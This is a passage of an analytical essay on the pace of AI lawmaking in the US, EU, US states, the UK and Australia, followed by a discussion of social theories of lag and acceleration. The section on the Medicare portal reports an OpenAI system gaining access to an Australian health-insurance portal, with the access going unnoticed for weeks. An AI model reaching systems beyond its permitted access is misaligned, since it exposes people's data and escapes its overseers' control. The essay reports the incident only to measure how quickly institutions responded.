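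*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that a model's release should be allowed when the review period expires. The government could restrict the model for longer only by naming a legal power that allows it and giving its reasons. This would prevent an agency from blocking a model through inaction while still letting it act on a real danger. The proposal works only if such a power exists, and the misuse of export controls in June suggests that existing powers don't fit well. De Mooy also wants every review to end with a written explanation and one of a few predefined outcomes, such as approval, approval with conditions or a delay of fixed length.

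Another U.S. Senate bill, S.2938, is closer to refusal by default. It would bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they had complied with its requirements to take part in a government evaluation programme and provide information, with fines of at least $1 million a day. But the ban depends on the developer's compliance, so it isn't the same as requiring an official to approve every release beforehand.

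### The European Commission's powers

The EU lets developers release models without asking permission. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, the training threshold for systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to examine such models before or after release.

Under the Act, a case can go through these steps:

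1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If the answers aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model. It first has to consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
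3. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter.
4. The Commission can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before such a measure, unless the case is too urgent.
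5. The Commission can fine a developer that has broken the rules, refused access or ignored a required measure. It must first send its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

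The Commission has no overall deadline for completing these steps. A case with two rounds of questions and a month-long evaluation could easily outlast a 56-day release interval, even if everyone cooperated. By the start of December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, so it had had little time to establish a usual pace. Under the exception for urgent cases, it could move faster when a model posed an immediate danger.

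These steps give developers much better protection than Anthropic had in June. A developer learns what the Commission thinks it did wrong, can respond, and can ask a court to review the decision. The EU spent years passing the law that set up this process, whereas the US government used a power it already had.

### Secrecy and presidential power

Governments have good reasons to keep some of a review secret. A published test of hacking abilities could give attackers useful methods, and developers could train their models to pass it. Companies may also be unwilling to hand over a version of a model without safeguards unless they trust officials to protect it. De Mooy accepts that the government should classify some technical details and that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle.

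She points out that older export controls combined secrecy with public rules. For decades the government published the encryption key length that made a product subject to controls, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the time limit and the possible outcomes. A company would then know whether its next model would probably need a review, without learning the test questions.

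*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large AI companies have read the secret framework but most open-source developers haven't. Companies that have read it can prepare for its rules. Trevor Horwitz, a security executive quoted by TechTarget, also expects larger developers to cope better with review periods, and thinks that participation could become an unofficial requirement. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has asked the White House to publish the framework.

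Legislators and voters can't judge government reviews without information about them. De Mooy reports that, days after Trump signed the June order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. She wants the government to publish at least the number of models it reviews, how long each review takes and the outcome. Those figures would let outsiders calculate a lag ratio for government reviews without helping an attacker.

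The legal scholars Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) had described this style of government before the events of June, in *Presidential Regulation*. They use that term for cases in which a president imposes new economic rules directly, using powers delegated by Congress or granted by the Constitution. President Biden's rules for AI developers are one of their examples. They argue that presidents can act faster this way because they don't have to follow the procedures that bind ordinary agencies, and because courts defer to them more, especially on foreign affairs and national security. But they also think the resulting rules are less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or normal agency rules.

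*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies the idea to both June interventions, which the government ended within weeks through informal negotiation. The match isn't exact, because Meyer and Sitaraman distinguish presidents' own rules from cases where presidents direct agencies' use of power, and the order to Anthropic came from an agency, the Commerce Department. The request to OpenAI wasn't a rule. But both interventions had the weaknesses that Meyer and Sitaraman describe. The government gave the public little explanation, and a hospital or bank that relied on Fable 5 couldn't predict when it would lose access or get it back.

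A review can be fast without this much discretion. The American AI Security Act would set a public deadline of at most 60 days. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. Such an agency could develop its own staff and tests before the next emergency, but Congress would have to pass a law first.

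## How long do laws and public inquiries take?

The European Union took a little over three years to turn a proposal for its AI Act into law, and two more to give the Commission power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. California passed a narrower law and brought it into effect within a year. The US Congress and the UK Parliament haven't passed a frontier AI law. Legislators can hold a hearing within weeks of learning about an incident, but they may not learn about it for months. Some of this time improves laws or makes them more acceptable to the public, but some is spent waiting for work that could have started earlier.

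### Five years from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The table shows what happened next, with a leading model at each date.

| Date | Step | Leading model | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 | – |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that covers general-purpose models | GPT-4 | 2 years 8 months |
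| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models | o3 | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | Claude Fable 5 | 5 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | – | 6 years 7 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems inside products | – | 7 years 3 months |

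The original proposal for the EU AI Act regulated AI by its purpose, with strict rules for uses such as law enforcement, and didn't define general-purpose AI. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) describes how this omission caused trouble in the last weeks of negotiation, when the EU's institutions were still arguing over whether to include the most capable models.

The slow passage of the EU's AI Act gave legislators the chance to correct a bad omission in the Commission's proposal. GPT-3 was already ten months old when the Commission proposed the Act, but the technology's importance became obvious only with ChatGPT, which came out 19 months after the proposal. If the EU had passed the Act in 18 months, the law would have had no specific rules for the models that now worry legislators most, and the EU would have had to amend it almost immediately.

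Negotiation took about half of the 63 months between the proposal and enforcement. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each had to agree on its own position before they could negotiate a common text. After the deal, formal adoption and publication took about seven months. Companies and regulators then had two years to prepare.

Companies need some of that time because they have to document how they trained a model and may struggle to reconstruct the details later. But the code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, was not published until 10 July 2025, only 23 days before the duties began. The Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. That is more than two years after the release of o3, which OpenAI may no longer sell by then.

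### Eight months to postpone the high-risk rules

The Act's high-risk duties apply to systems used in sensitive areas, such as recruitment, education and border control, and to safety components in products such as lifts. They were due to begin in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for products. The EU has postponed the first date by 16 months, to December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to August 2028. The separate duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates, so the postponement is weak evidence that the EU is delaying oversight of frontier models themselves.

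The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives two main reasons for it. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. A standard turns a broad legal duty into steps that an engineer can follow and an assessor can check. Under EU law, a company that follows the relevant harmonised standard can presume that it meets the duty. Without one, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires and risks getting it wrong.

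The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates below come from Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment itself, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Step | Finished | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament and Council settle their positions | 26 March 2026 | 127 |
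| They agree on a common text | 7 May | 42 |
| Parliament approves it | 16 June | 40 |
| Council approves it | 29 June | 13 |
| Signature and publication | 24 July | 25 |
| Entry into force | 27 July | 3 |

The amendment took 250 days, about a fifth of the time the original Act took to reach the same point. In those 250 days, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released 12 flagship models. One developer's median release interval was about 48 days for intervals ending in 2026, which gives a lag ratio of 5.2.

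Legislators worked quickly partly because they had a deadline. The duties they wanted to postpone were due to begin on 2 August, but EU laws normally take effect 20 days after publication, which would have been 13 August. They therefore cut the wait to three days. A first attempt at a deal still failed in April, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Mondaq attributes the delay to a dispute over the list of product safety laws that the Act works alongside.

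The politics were also easier than in 2021. Business groups wanted more time, and a missing standard is a concrete problem that legislators can address by changing a date. Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, though more than a quarter of those who took part abstained, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

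The EU gave up some scrutiny to move this quickly. Niestadt, who works for the Parliament's research service, describes the Commission's consultations as "quite brief", and its call for evidence lasted four weeks. The Commission also skipped a separate impact assessment, saying the changes were technical, even though Parliament had asked for one with every proposal. It estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Without a full assessment, legislators had much less information about how the delay might harm people whom a faulty high-risk system turned down for a job or a visa.

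The same amendment shows that the EU can create a new duty fairly quickly. During the process, legislators added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which isn't among the main changes Niestadt lists in the Commission's proposal. The ban applies from December 2026, about a year after the proposal. It needed agreement that the practice was wrong, and companies could begin to comply without waiting for a new technical standard. High-risk duties need much more technical work because they cover uses as different as exam marking and lifts.

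Legislators may have to postpone the high-risk duties again. The Commission wanted the duties to start 6 or 12 months after it had confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Parliament and the Council instead made those two dates the fixed start dates. Companies can plan more easily around a fixed date, but if the standards are still missing in late 2027, the EU will face the same problem as in 2026.

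### California, New York and Illinois

American states have been quicker, though how much quicker depends on where the count starts.

| Law | Introduced | Signed | Duty begins | Time from introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | About 12 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | Registration from November 2026, main duties from 1 January 2027 | About 20 months |
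| Illinois, SB 315 | Early 2025 | July 2026 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Nearly 3 years |

The Illinois figure covers only the audit duty. The date of introduction is also a weak starting point there, because Illinois legislators often put new text into an old bill. The first audit duty begins about 17 months after the governor's signature. California's main duties began three months after signature, and New York's began a year after.

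California's 12 months for SB 53 don't include an earlier attempt. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* first set out the approach that SB 53 follows. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check what the companies say. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, California took almost 23 months, including the time spent finding a version the governor would sign.

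California could also move fast because SB 53 left hard decisions for later. The law has developers write their own safety frameworks, so the state didn't have to wait for a technical standard. But Ziosi and co-authors list basic matters that California was still settling a year after the law passed, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through reports of AI incidents. The EU has had to wait because it tried to settle more of the detail before its high-risk duties began.

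In New York, much of the time passed after legislators had voted. They approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later, after negotiating changes. The main duties take effect a year after the signing. WXXI News reports that developers have to register with the state from November 2026.

Colorado was early to pass a broad AI law, its 2024 AI Act, but had to replace it before companies were required to comply. The act faced lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and from the US Justice Department. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The new law relies mostly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, says the new law drops many of the original's safety and testing requirements.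 It takes effect in January 2027, more than two and a half years after Colorado passed the first version.

Ziosi and co-authors call this problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. They propose passing laws like SB 53 that produce evidence for better laws later. Their argument is a good reason to require disclosure early, since a disclosure rule can be useful even if legislators have misjudged which risks matter most, but it is a weaker reason to accept disclosure alone for long.

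### Congress leaves for an election

In mid-September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had warned about the dangers of their own technology, members of the US Congress began to demand quick action. Most of them were due to leave Washington that week and return after the November election, according to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards.

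The recess was only part of the problem. Johnson, a Republican, thought that AI companies should decide for themselves whether to slow down, and that a government moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for immediate legislation. But NEPM also reports that Democrats seemed ready to wait, because they expected to control at least one chamber from January.

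The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January 2027, about 16 weeks after the calls for urgent action. Anthropic and Google released four flagship models in the first eight of those weeks.

Any bill that hasn't passed before the current Congress ends will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Bills facing this deadline include the American AI Security Act, which would set a review deadline for new models, and the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would create federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for the largest developers. As introduced, it would also bar states from adding their own duties in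 those areas. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte hadn't accepted the changes by the start of December.

Congress has argued for more than a year about whether federal AI law should override state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the White House kept looking for other ways to block those laws. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) argues that the dispute is delaying safety measures that have broader support. He works for a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, so he has a stake in separating the two issues. The industry replies that companies can't easily follow 50 sets of rules. Both concerns are serious, but Congress could pass a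 rule on reporting incidents without settling whether federal law should override the states.

A Democratic majority won't remove the other obstacles. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that hearings and demands for documents will come first, because a majority can start those without the president's agreement. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. If President Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and around 31 Republican representatives to override the veto. Attention will also soon turn to the 2028 presidential election.

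Congress has run out of time to pass AI legislation before. In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, promised it within "months", according to Fox News' *The rise of AI*. By February 2024, people involved in the process were telling reporters they doubted a broad bill would pass before that year's election, according to CNN's *AI could disrupt the election* (2024). One policy analyst thought Congress had perhaps six months of useful time left that year. Elections therefore take up a large part of every second year in Congress, whatever is happening in AI.

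The UK has had less excuse for delay, because the government elected in July 2024 has a large majority. It promised that month to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models, but its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026, 26 months later, lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The UK's AI Security Institute has gained technical skill by testing frontier models, but developers can still refuse to take part.

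### The Medicare portal

Legislators can question a company long before they are ready to regulate it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI system gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

| Period | Days | What had to happen |
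|---|---|---|
| 18 June to August | 44–74 | OpenAI had to notice the access |
| August to 10 September | 10–40 | OpenAI had to tell the government |
| 10 September to 6 October | 26 | Parliament had to arrange a hearing |

The hearing took place 110 days after the access. Parliament had nothing to act on for the first 84 of those days because OpenAI hadn't yet told the government. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra during that time.

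The whole episode has a lag ratio of about 2 against OpenAI's usual 56-day release interval, while Parliament's share has a ratio of about 0.5. Parliament could have saved at most 26 days by acting faster, and probably fewer, because members need time to read documents and call witnesses. Counting from the day of the access could therefore easily make Parliament look slower than it was.

The two earlier delays need different remedies. A rule requiring companies to report incidents would shorten only the second, between detection and reporting. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia that quickly, it would have reported the access by 2 September at the latest, between 8 and 38 days earlier than it did. But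 a report made within 48 hours of detection is still late if detection takes two months. Shortening that first delay would require better monitoring by the company or the portal's owner.

US committees can move at a similar speed when an issue gets enough attention. On 29 October 2026, the New York Times published allegations about Nvidia's links to a customer suspected of helping to get restricted chips to China. A Senate committee scheduled Nvidia's chief executive to testify on 3 December, 35 days later. Responses to AI incidents might soon become quicker. Lau and colleagues describe a new cross-party AI caucus in the House that plans to assess the causes of an incident quickly and advise other members.

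A public inquiry takes longer than a hearing. Australia's royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that demanded repayments many welfare recipients didn't owe, ran from August 2022 to July 2023. At today's pace, an AI developer would release five or six flagship models in that time. But the commission could compel witnesses and documents, and new software wouldn't have made its findings out of date, because it was examining why officials had let the scheme continue. A hearing suits urgent questions about what happened and whether it could soon happen again, while an inquiry is better for establishing who knew about a failure and why nobody stopped it.

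### What deliberation buys

Deliberation gives people outside government a chance to change a law before it binds them. The text of the EU's postponement, for example, changed in the eight months between the Commission's proposal and the final law. The Commission wanted to let companies skip registering a system in an EU database if they had decided for themselves that it wasn't high-risk. Civil society groups and the EU's data protection authorities objected, and the final law keeps the registration but simplifies it. The Commission also wanted to drop companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI, but the final law keeps a softer duty to help them learn. Doctors' representatives asked for stricter limits on using sensitive personal data to correct bias, and the final law allows such use only where strictly necessary.

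Legislators might have made some of these changes even without the objections, but all three went in the direction critics had asked for. A process of a few weeks would have given the critics little time to notice the problem or persuade anyone.

Advance notice also lets companies plan. A business that knows its duties 16 months ahead can design a product around them. By contrast, customers of Claude Fable 5 lost access within hours when the US government used export controls in June. The benefit depends on the rules not changing. A company that hired staff in 2025 to meet the EU's original high-risk deadline, or Colorado's, paid for preparation it didn't yet need.

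Public consent is the hardest benefit of waiting to measure. Congress left AI legislation until after the election, which let voters influence who would decide on it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. A law passed after such an election has a better claim to public support than one passed in a panic in September. But the poll combined two subjects, and someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion about testing frontier models. The election gave legislators a reason to act on AI but did not show which bill voters wanted.

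The EU could have had these benefits and still finished its standards on time. If the standards and national authorities had been ready, the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems could have begun in August 2026, 16 months earlier than they now will, without skipping any vote or consultation. Standards bodies can start work while legislators are still negotiating, although they may have to redo some of it when the text changes. Governments can also choose and fund a supervisor before the duties begin.

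The EU could also cut some of the 81 days between the political deal on the amendment and its entry into force. Legislators need part of that time to check and translate the text, and Parliament has to vote on what its negotiators agreed. But few people outside the institutions can change the text by then, so translating it faster and voting earlier would do little to reduce the public's influence.

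Emborg also suggests saving time by letting the Commission update lists of high-risk uses through delegated acts. These change minor parts of a law without repeating the full legislative procedure, and either Parliament or the Council can block them. Emborg accepts that this reduces democratic legitimacy, because the elected Parliament would no longer have to approve each change. Delegated acts work best for details such as a computing threshold, where legislators have already agreed on the aim, and would be a bad way to decide whether to regulate general-purpose models at all.

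Members of Congress could settle in advance which committee handles AI. As recently as October, Jeffries hadn't ruled out a special panel, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction, according to Lau and colleagues. The public gains very little from delay over this question. A dispute about whether developers should be liable for the harm their models cause does need time, so that people who would pay for the law or depend on it can make their case.

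## Why do different parts of society run at different speeds?

Elections, late technical standards and disputes over jurisdiction explain some of the delay in making AI law. But people complained about slow laws long before AI models existed, and since the 1920s sociologists and political theorists have looked for more general explanations. William Ogburn thought that laws and customs lag behind technology. Niklas Luhmann thought that law, politics, science and the economy each work in their own way, so none can set the pace of the others. Hartmut Rosa argues that modern societies keep speeding up while democratic debate can't, and William Scheuerman adds that this favours presidents and ministers over parliaments. Each theory helps explain the different speeds, but the evidence that society as a whole is accelerating is weaker than the evidence that technology is. Similar countries have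 also taken very different lengths of time to regulate the same technology, so technology alone can't explain the differences.

### Ogburn's cultural lag

The American sociologist Ogburn introduced the idea of cultural lag in 1922. He separated material culture, such as houses, factories and machines, from non-material culture, such as customs, beliefs and laws. He used the term "adaptive culture" for the part of non-material culture that exists to help people live with material things. Rules for handling a machine are entirely adaptive, while the family and religion are only partly so.

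In a typical case of cultural lag, a law suits the material conditions of its time reasonably well. The conditions then change, but the law stays the same for a while and fits them less well. Eventually people change the law and the fit improves. The lag is the time between the two changes.

Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents. When most Americans farmed or worked with hand tools, accidents were fairly rare, and an injured person could sue whoever had been negligent. Factories and railways made accidents common, but from about 1840 courts accepted three defences that protected employers from most claims. An employer could argue that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, that the worker was partly to blame, or that another employee's carelessness had caused the injury.

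Workers' compensation laws replaced this search for a guilty party with an almost automatic payment based on the injury. Five states had such laws in force at the start of 1912, and 42 of the 48 did by the end of 1921. Ogburn dated the change to about 1915.

He found it harder to say when the states should have acted, because industry had grown gradually and nobody had counted the early accidents. He therefore estimated them. About 3.5 million men worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade in 1870. If they died at work at the rate he calculated for 1913, about one per thousand each year, then:

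3,500,000 × 0.001 = 3,500 deaths a year

Later figures showed about 30 injuries lasting four weeks or more for every death, which suggests roughly 100,000 such injuries in 1870. Ogburn thought this would have justified compensation even if the true rate was half as high. He concluded that the country had needed compensation laws by sometime between 1850 and 1870, so the lag was 45 to 65 years.

Ogburn gave several reasons for such delays. An institution often depends on more than one thing, so a change in industry may not alter it if family life stays the same. People also attach moral value to familiar arrangements. Inventions accumulate and provide the materials for further inventions, but he doubted that religion or the family developed this way. An early review of his theory, *Social Change*, lists compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws as other adjustments that came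 only after industrial work had disrupted family life. But Ogburn didn't claim that technology always changes first. He thought people could adapt in advance, though only with a great deal of planning and prediction.

His own evidence shows that technology can't explain the length of a lag. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s and Britain in the 1890s, a generation before most American states, though factories had given all these countries a reason to change the law. American courts caused much of the delay. Maryland, Montana and New York passed compensation laws between 1902 and 1910, but judges ruled all three unconstitutional. A New Yorker injured in early 1912 could therefore go without compensation even though the legislature had passed a law to provide it.

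### Luhmann's separate systems

The German sociologist Luhmann, who wrote mainly between the 1960s and 1990s, saw modern society as a set of specialised systems with nobody in overall charge, rather than as a fast material part and a slow cultural part. He thought each system consists of its own kind of communication. Legal communication settles whether something is legal or illegal. Economic communication consists of payments, scientific communication deals with whether claims are true, and political communication deals with who holds power and what they decide for everyone.

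Each communication in a system follows from others of the same kind. A court ruling needs a claim, a statute and usually some earlier rulings. Money can pay for a lawyer, but a payment isn't a legal argument, and selling a ruling is a crime. An outside event affects a system only after someone has turned it into that system's kind of communication.

Suppose a factory leaks a toxic chemical. Investors may sell the company's shares within minutes. Scientists may need months to measure the harm and publish their results. A court can't begin until somebody sues, and then it has to hear both sides. Ministers may respond faster or slower depending on how close the next election is. If a minister orders the scientists to report by Friday, their report may be wrong.

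Rosa's *What Is Social Acceleration?* summarises Luhmann's view of time. For Luhmann, a system's present is the period in which expectations stay stable enough to base decisions on. He thought these periods were getting shorter in modern society, and that constantly having to revise expectations caused more difficulty than the changes themselves.

Luhmann accepted that the systems affect one another. A contract connects law with the economy because it creates a legal duty and leads to a payment, and a constitution connects law with politics. But this influence is limited. A new tax may change what companies buy within weeks, though it doesn't determine what they buy instead. If Luhmann is right, speeding up one system won't make the others keep up, and may make the systems harder to coordinate.

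This theory is hard to disprove because it can explain either a fast or a slow response. If judges respond quickly to a scandal, the explanation is that the scandal disturbed the legal system, and if they respond slowly, it is that the legal system is keeping its own pace. Its claim that no system can set another's pace is also true only in a limited sense, since legislators can give a court a deadline, and in 2020 many governments closed most shops within days. The theory is more useful as a warning that a deadline can shorten a process without supplying the evidence or reasoning the process needs.

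### Rosa's three kinds of acceleration

Rosa, also a German sociologist, defines acceleration as an increase in quantity per unit of time. The quantity can be kilometres travelled, messages sent or jobs held over a working life. He distinguishes three kinds of acceleration because people often treat them as one.

| Kind | What speeds up | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical acceleration | Processes that people deliberately make faster to reach a goal | Transport, communication, production |
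| Acceleration of social change | The rate at which habits, relationships and institutions change | More frequent changes of job, partner or political party |
| Acceleration of the pace of life | The number of things people do or experience in a given time | Shorter meals, less sleep, doing two things at once |

Faster machines should give people more free time, yet people in rich countries increasingly complain of having too little. Rosa's explanation is that the amount people do grows faster than the speed at which they can do it. The time a task takes is:

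time = quantity / speed

If companies release three times as many AI models and reviewers take half as long to review each one, the total reviewing time still rises by half (3 / 2 = 1.5).

Rosa cites a 1975 American survey of 2,406 people. Owners of washing machines spent four minutes more at home each day than people without one, and a vacuum cleaner saved only one minute. These differences are tiny, and owners may have had larger families or houses, so the survey is weak evidence that appliances increase housework but better evidence that they hadn't freed much time.

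The three kinds of acceleration can reinforce one another. The philosopher Bart Zantvoort, summarizing Rosa's work, mentions that cars led people to live further from their jobs. If we extend his example, towns then spread out and shops move to their edges, which is a social change. People fit more journeys into a day, so the pace of life rises. Because they are short of time, they want faster roads and cars, and the cycle starts again.

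Rosa also describes forces that drive the circle from outside. Competition rewards companies that produce and sell faster. Many people hope to fit as much experience as possible into one life. As society divides into more specialised systems of the kind Luhmann described, people have more to coordinate. But none of these links is automatic. For example, a faster computer chip has no effect on social change if nobody changes their habits.

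### The shrinking of the present

Rosa defines faster social change as a shrinking of the present, an idea he borrows from the philosopher Hermann Lübbe. The present here means the period in which past experience remains a good guide to what will happen next. When it shrinks, people's knowledge and expectations go out of date sooner. For example, AI researchers could use the corrected FrontierMath problems to tell the best models apart for only about three months.

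According to Zantvoort, Rosa divides modern history into three periods. Until about 1800, social change usually took several generations, so a son could expect to follow his father's trade. From then until about 1970, men could choose an occupation but generally kept it for life. Since then, people have often changed jobs or even professions.

Rosa allows that the present may shrink in some parts of society but stay the same length, or even grow, in others. He calls it desynchronisation when some parts speed up more than others and their timing no longer matches.

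Rosa sees democracy as one of the most serious cases. Citizens have to find out what is at stake, organise, hear objections and sometimes change their minds before a majority can settle on what it wants. Technology speeds up only parts of this process. Rosa notes that people can transfer data at the speed of light but can't generate it that fast, and the same is true of arguments. If 30 witnesses each speak to a committee for 20 minutes, its members have to listen for ten hours. Video links would save the witnesses travel time but wouldn't shorten the hearing.

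Faster change also gives legislators more new questions to answer and less time for each. At the same time, Rosa thinks citizens with fewer shared customs and assumptions need longer to agree. Zantvoort reports Rosa's conclusion that democratic politics has become reactive and ineffective, because slow deliberation can no longer control technology and the economy. The result is a "frenetic standstill", in which everything keeps moving but nothing important changes.

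Debate takes time, but Rosa's argument doesn't establish how much. The EU amended its AI Act much faster than it had passed the original, though with less scrutiny, as Rosa would expect. Because the same institutions can work at different speeds, an estimate of how long democracy needs has to start from a particular decision.

### Scheuerman on the separation of powers

The American political theorist Scheuerman asks which institutions gain power when there is less time to decide. His *Time and the Separation of Powers* (2024) examines the assumptions about time behind the division of government into legislature, executive and courts. In his account, legislatures make general rules for future cases, and courts judge past disputes. The executive deals with the present, and constitutional designers expected it to act quickly.

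This division works best when a law still fits the cases that arise several years after legislators pass it. If conditions change too fast, legislators can't foresee those cases, and judges have to apply rules written for different circumstances. It then becomes tempting to let a president or minister decide as events unfold.

Scheuerman doesn't think slowness is a fault in itself. In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*, he explains that the framers of the US Constitution deliberately built delay into lawmaking. A bill has to pass two chambers and survive a possible veto, which gives opponents time to respond and makes lawmakers less likely to pass a law in a sudden panic. Amending the Constitution is harder still, since as few as 13 of the 99 state legislative chambers can block a change.

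These safeguards become a handicap when the economy and society change quickly. People who can't amend a constitution find other ways to update it, and Scheuerman worries that the fastest ways are often less democratic. Judges, for instance, can reinterpret its text. During the New Deal of the 1930s, President Franklin Roosevelt rejected seeking an amendment because the country could "no longer afford the luxury of twenty-year lags".

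Emergency powers are another way for governments to act quickly. In *The Economic State of Emergency*, Scheuerman describes how governments extended these powers from wars and rebellions to economic problems. In 1933, Roosevelt asked for powers as great as those he would have in a foreign invasion. President Richard Nixon declared an emergency to end a postal strike in 1970, and Argentina's legislators later gave President Carlos Menem broad emergency powers over the economy. Both left-wing and right-wing governments used such powers, and two US senators concluded in 1974 that emergency government had become normal.

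IPS Journal's *Welcome to high speed democracy* applies the argument to more recent politics and warns that a small group of ruling-party politicians can end up governing by decree. The US government's interventions over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026 may be another example.

But Congress acted fast in the first hundred days of Roosevelt's presidency, passing about a dozen important emergency laws. It did so partly by giving him the power to make later decisions. Legislators can therefore lose influence by choosing to delegate, even when they aren't deadlocked and nobody else has moved faster.

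### Schmitt's motorised legislator

Scheuerman's work on emergency powers draws on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who supported the Nazis. Schmitt described the "motorised legislator" in an essay published in 1950. *Carl Schmitt's European Jurisprudence* (von Bogdandy, Mehring and Hussain, 2022) includes an English translation.

Schmitt argued that European countries began to legislate much faster after 1914, as they dealt with war, revolution and inflation. Parliaments passed broad laws that authorised governments to issue binding decrees and directives, which increasingly replaced statutes. He treated the German enabling act of 4 August 1914 as a turning point.

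He was particularly worried about the effect on legal scholarship. He cited an old saying that one stroke of a legislator's pen can turn whole libraries into waste paper. Scholars and judges need time to work out how a set of rules fits together. If the rules keep changing, the officials who issue them also become the main authority on what they mean, and independent lawyers have less chance to restrain those officials.

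In the 1930s, Schmitt used a related argument against liberal democracy. Legislators write a statute based on what they know at the time, but officials have to apply it to later conditions, so he thought statutes would always come too late to manage a changing economy. Scheuerman reports that Schmitt wanted to give up general statutes and the separation of powers, and praised the Nazis for doing so.

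Scheuerman accepts that the time lag is real but rejects Schmitt's remedy and most of his explanation. Schmitt mainly blamed legal positivism, the doctrine that identifies law with the rules a state has enacted. Scheuerman doubts this doctrine had enough practical influence to change so many governments. He puts more weight on capitalism, because companies can make more profit by producing and selling faster.

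Several liberal democracies used wide emergency powers for decades while courts and legislatures kept some control, so Schmitt was also wrong to think that they couldn't combine such powers with their principles. Germany's rule by decree did precede a dictatorship, but Schmitt was partly describing a danger he had helped to create as a prominent adviser to the governments that ruled this way from 1930 to 1933.

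### Connolly's defence of speed

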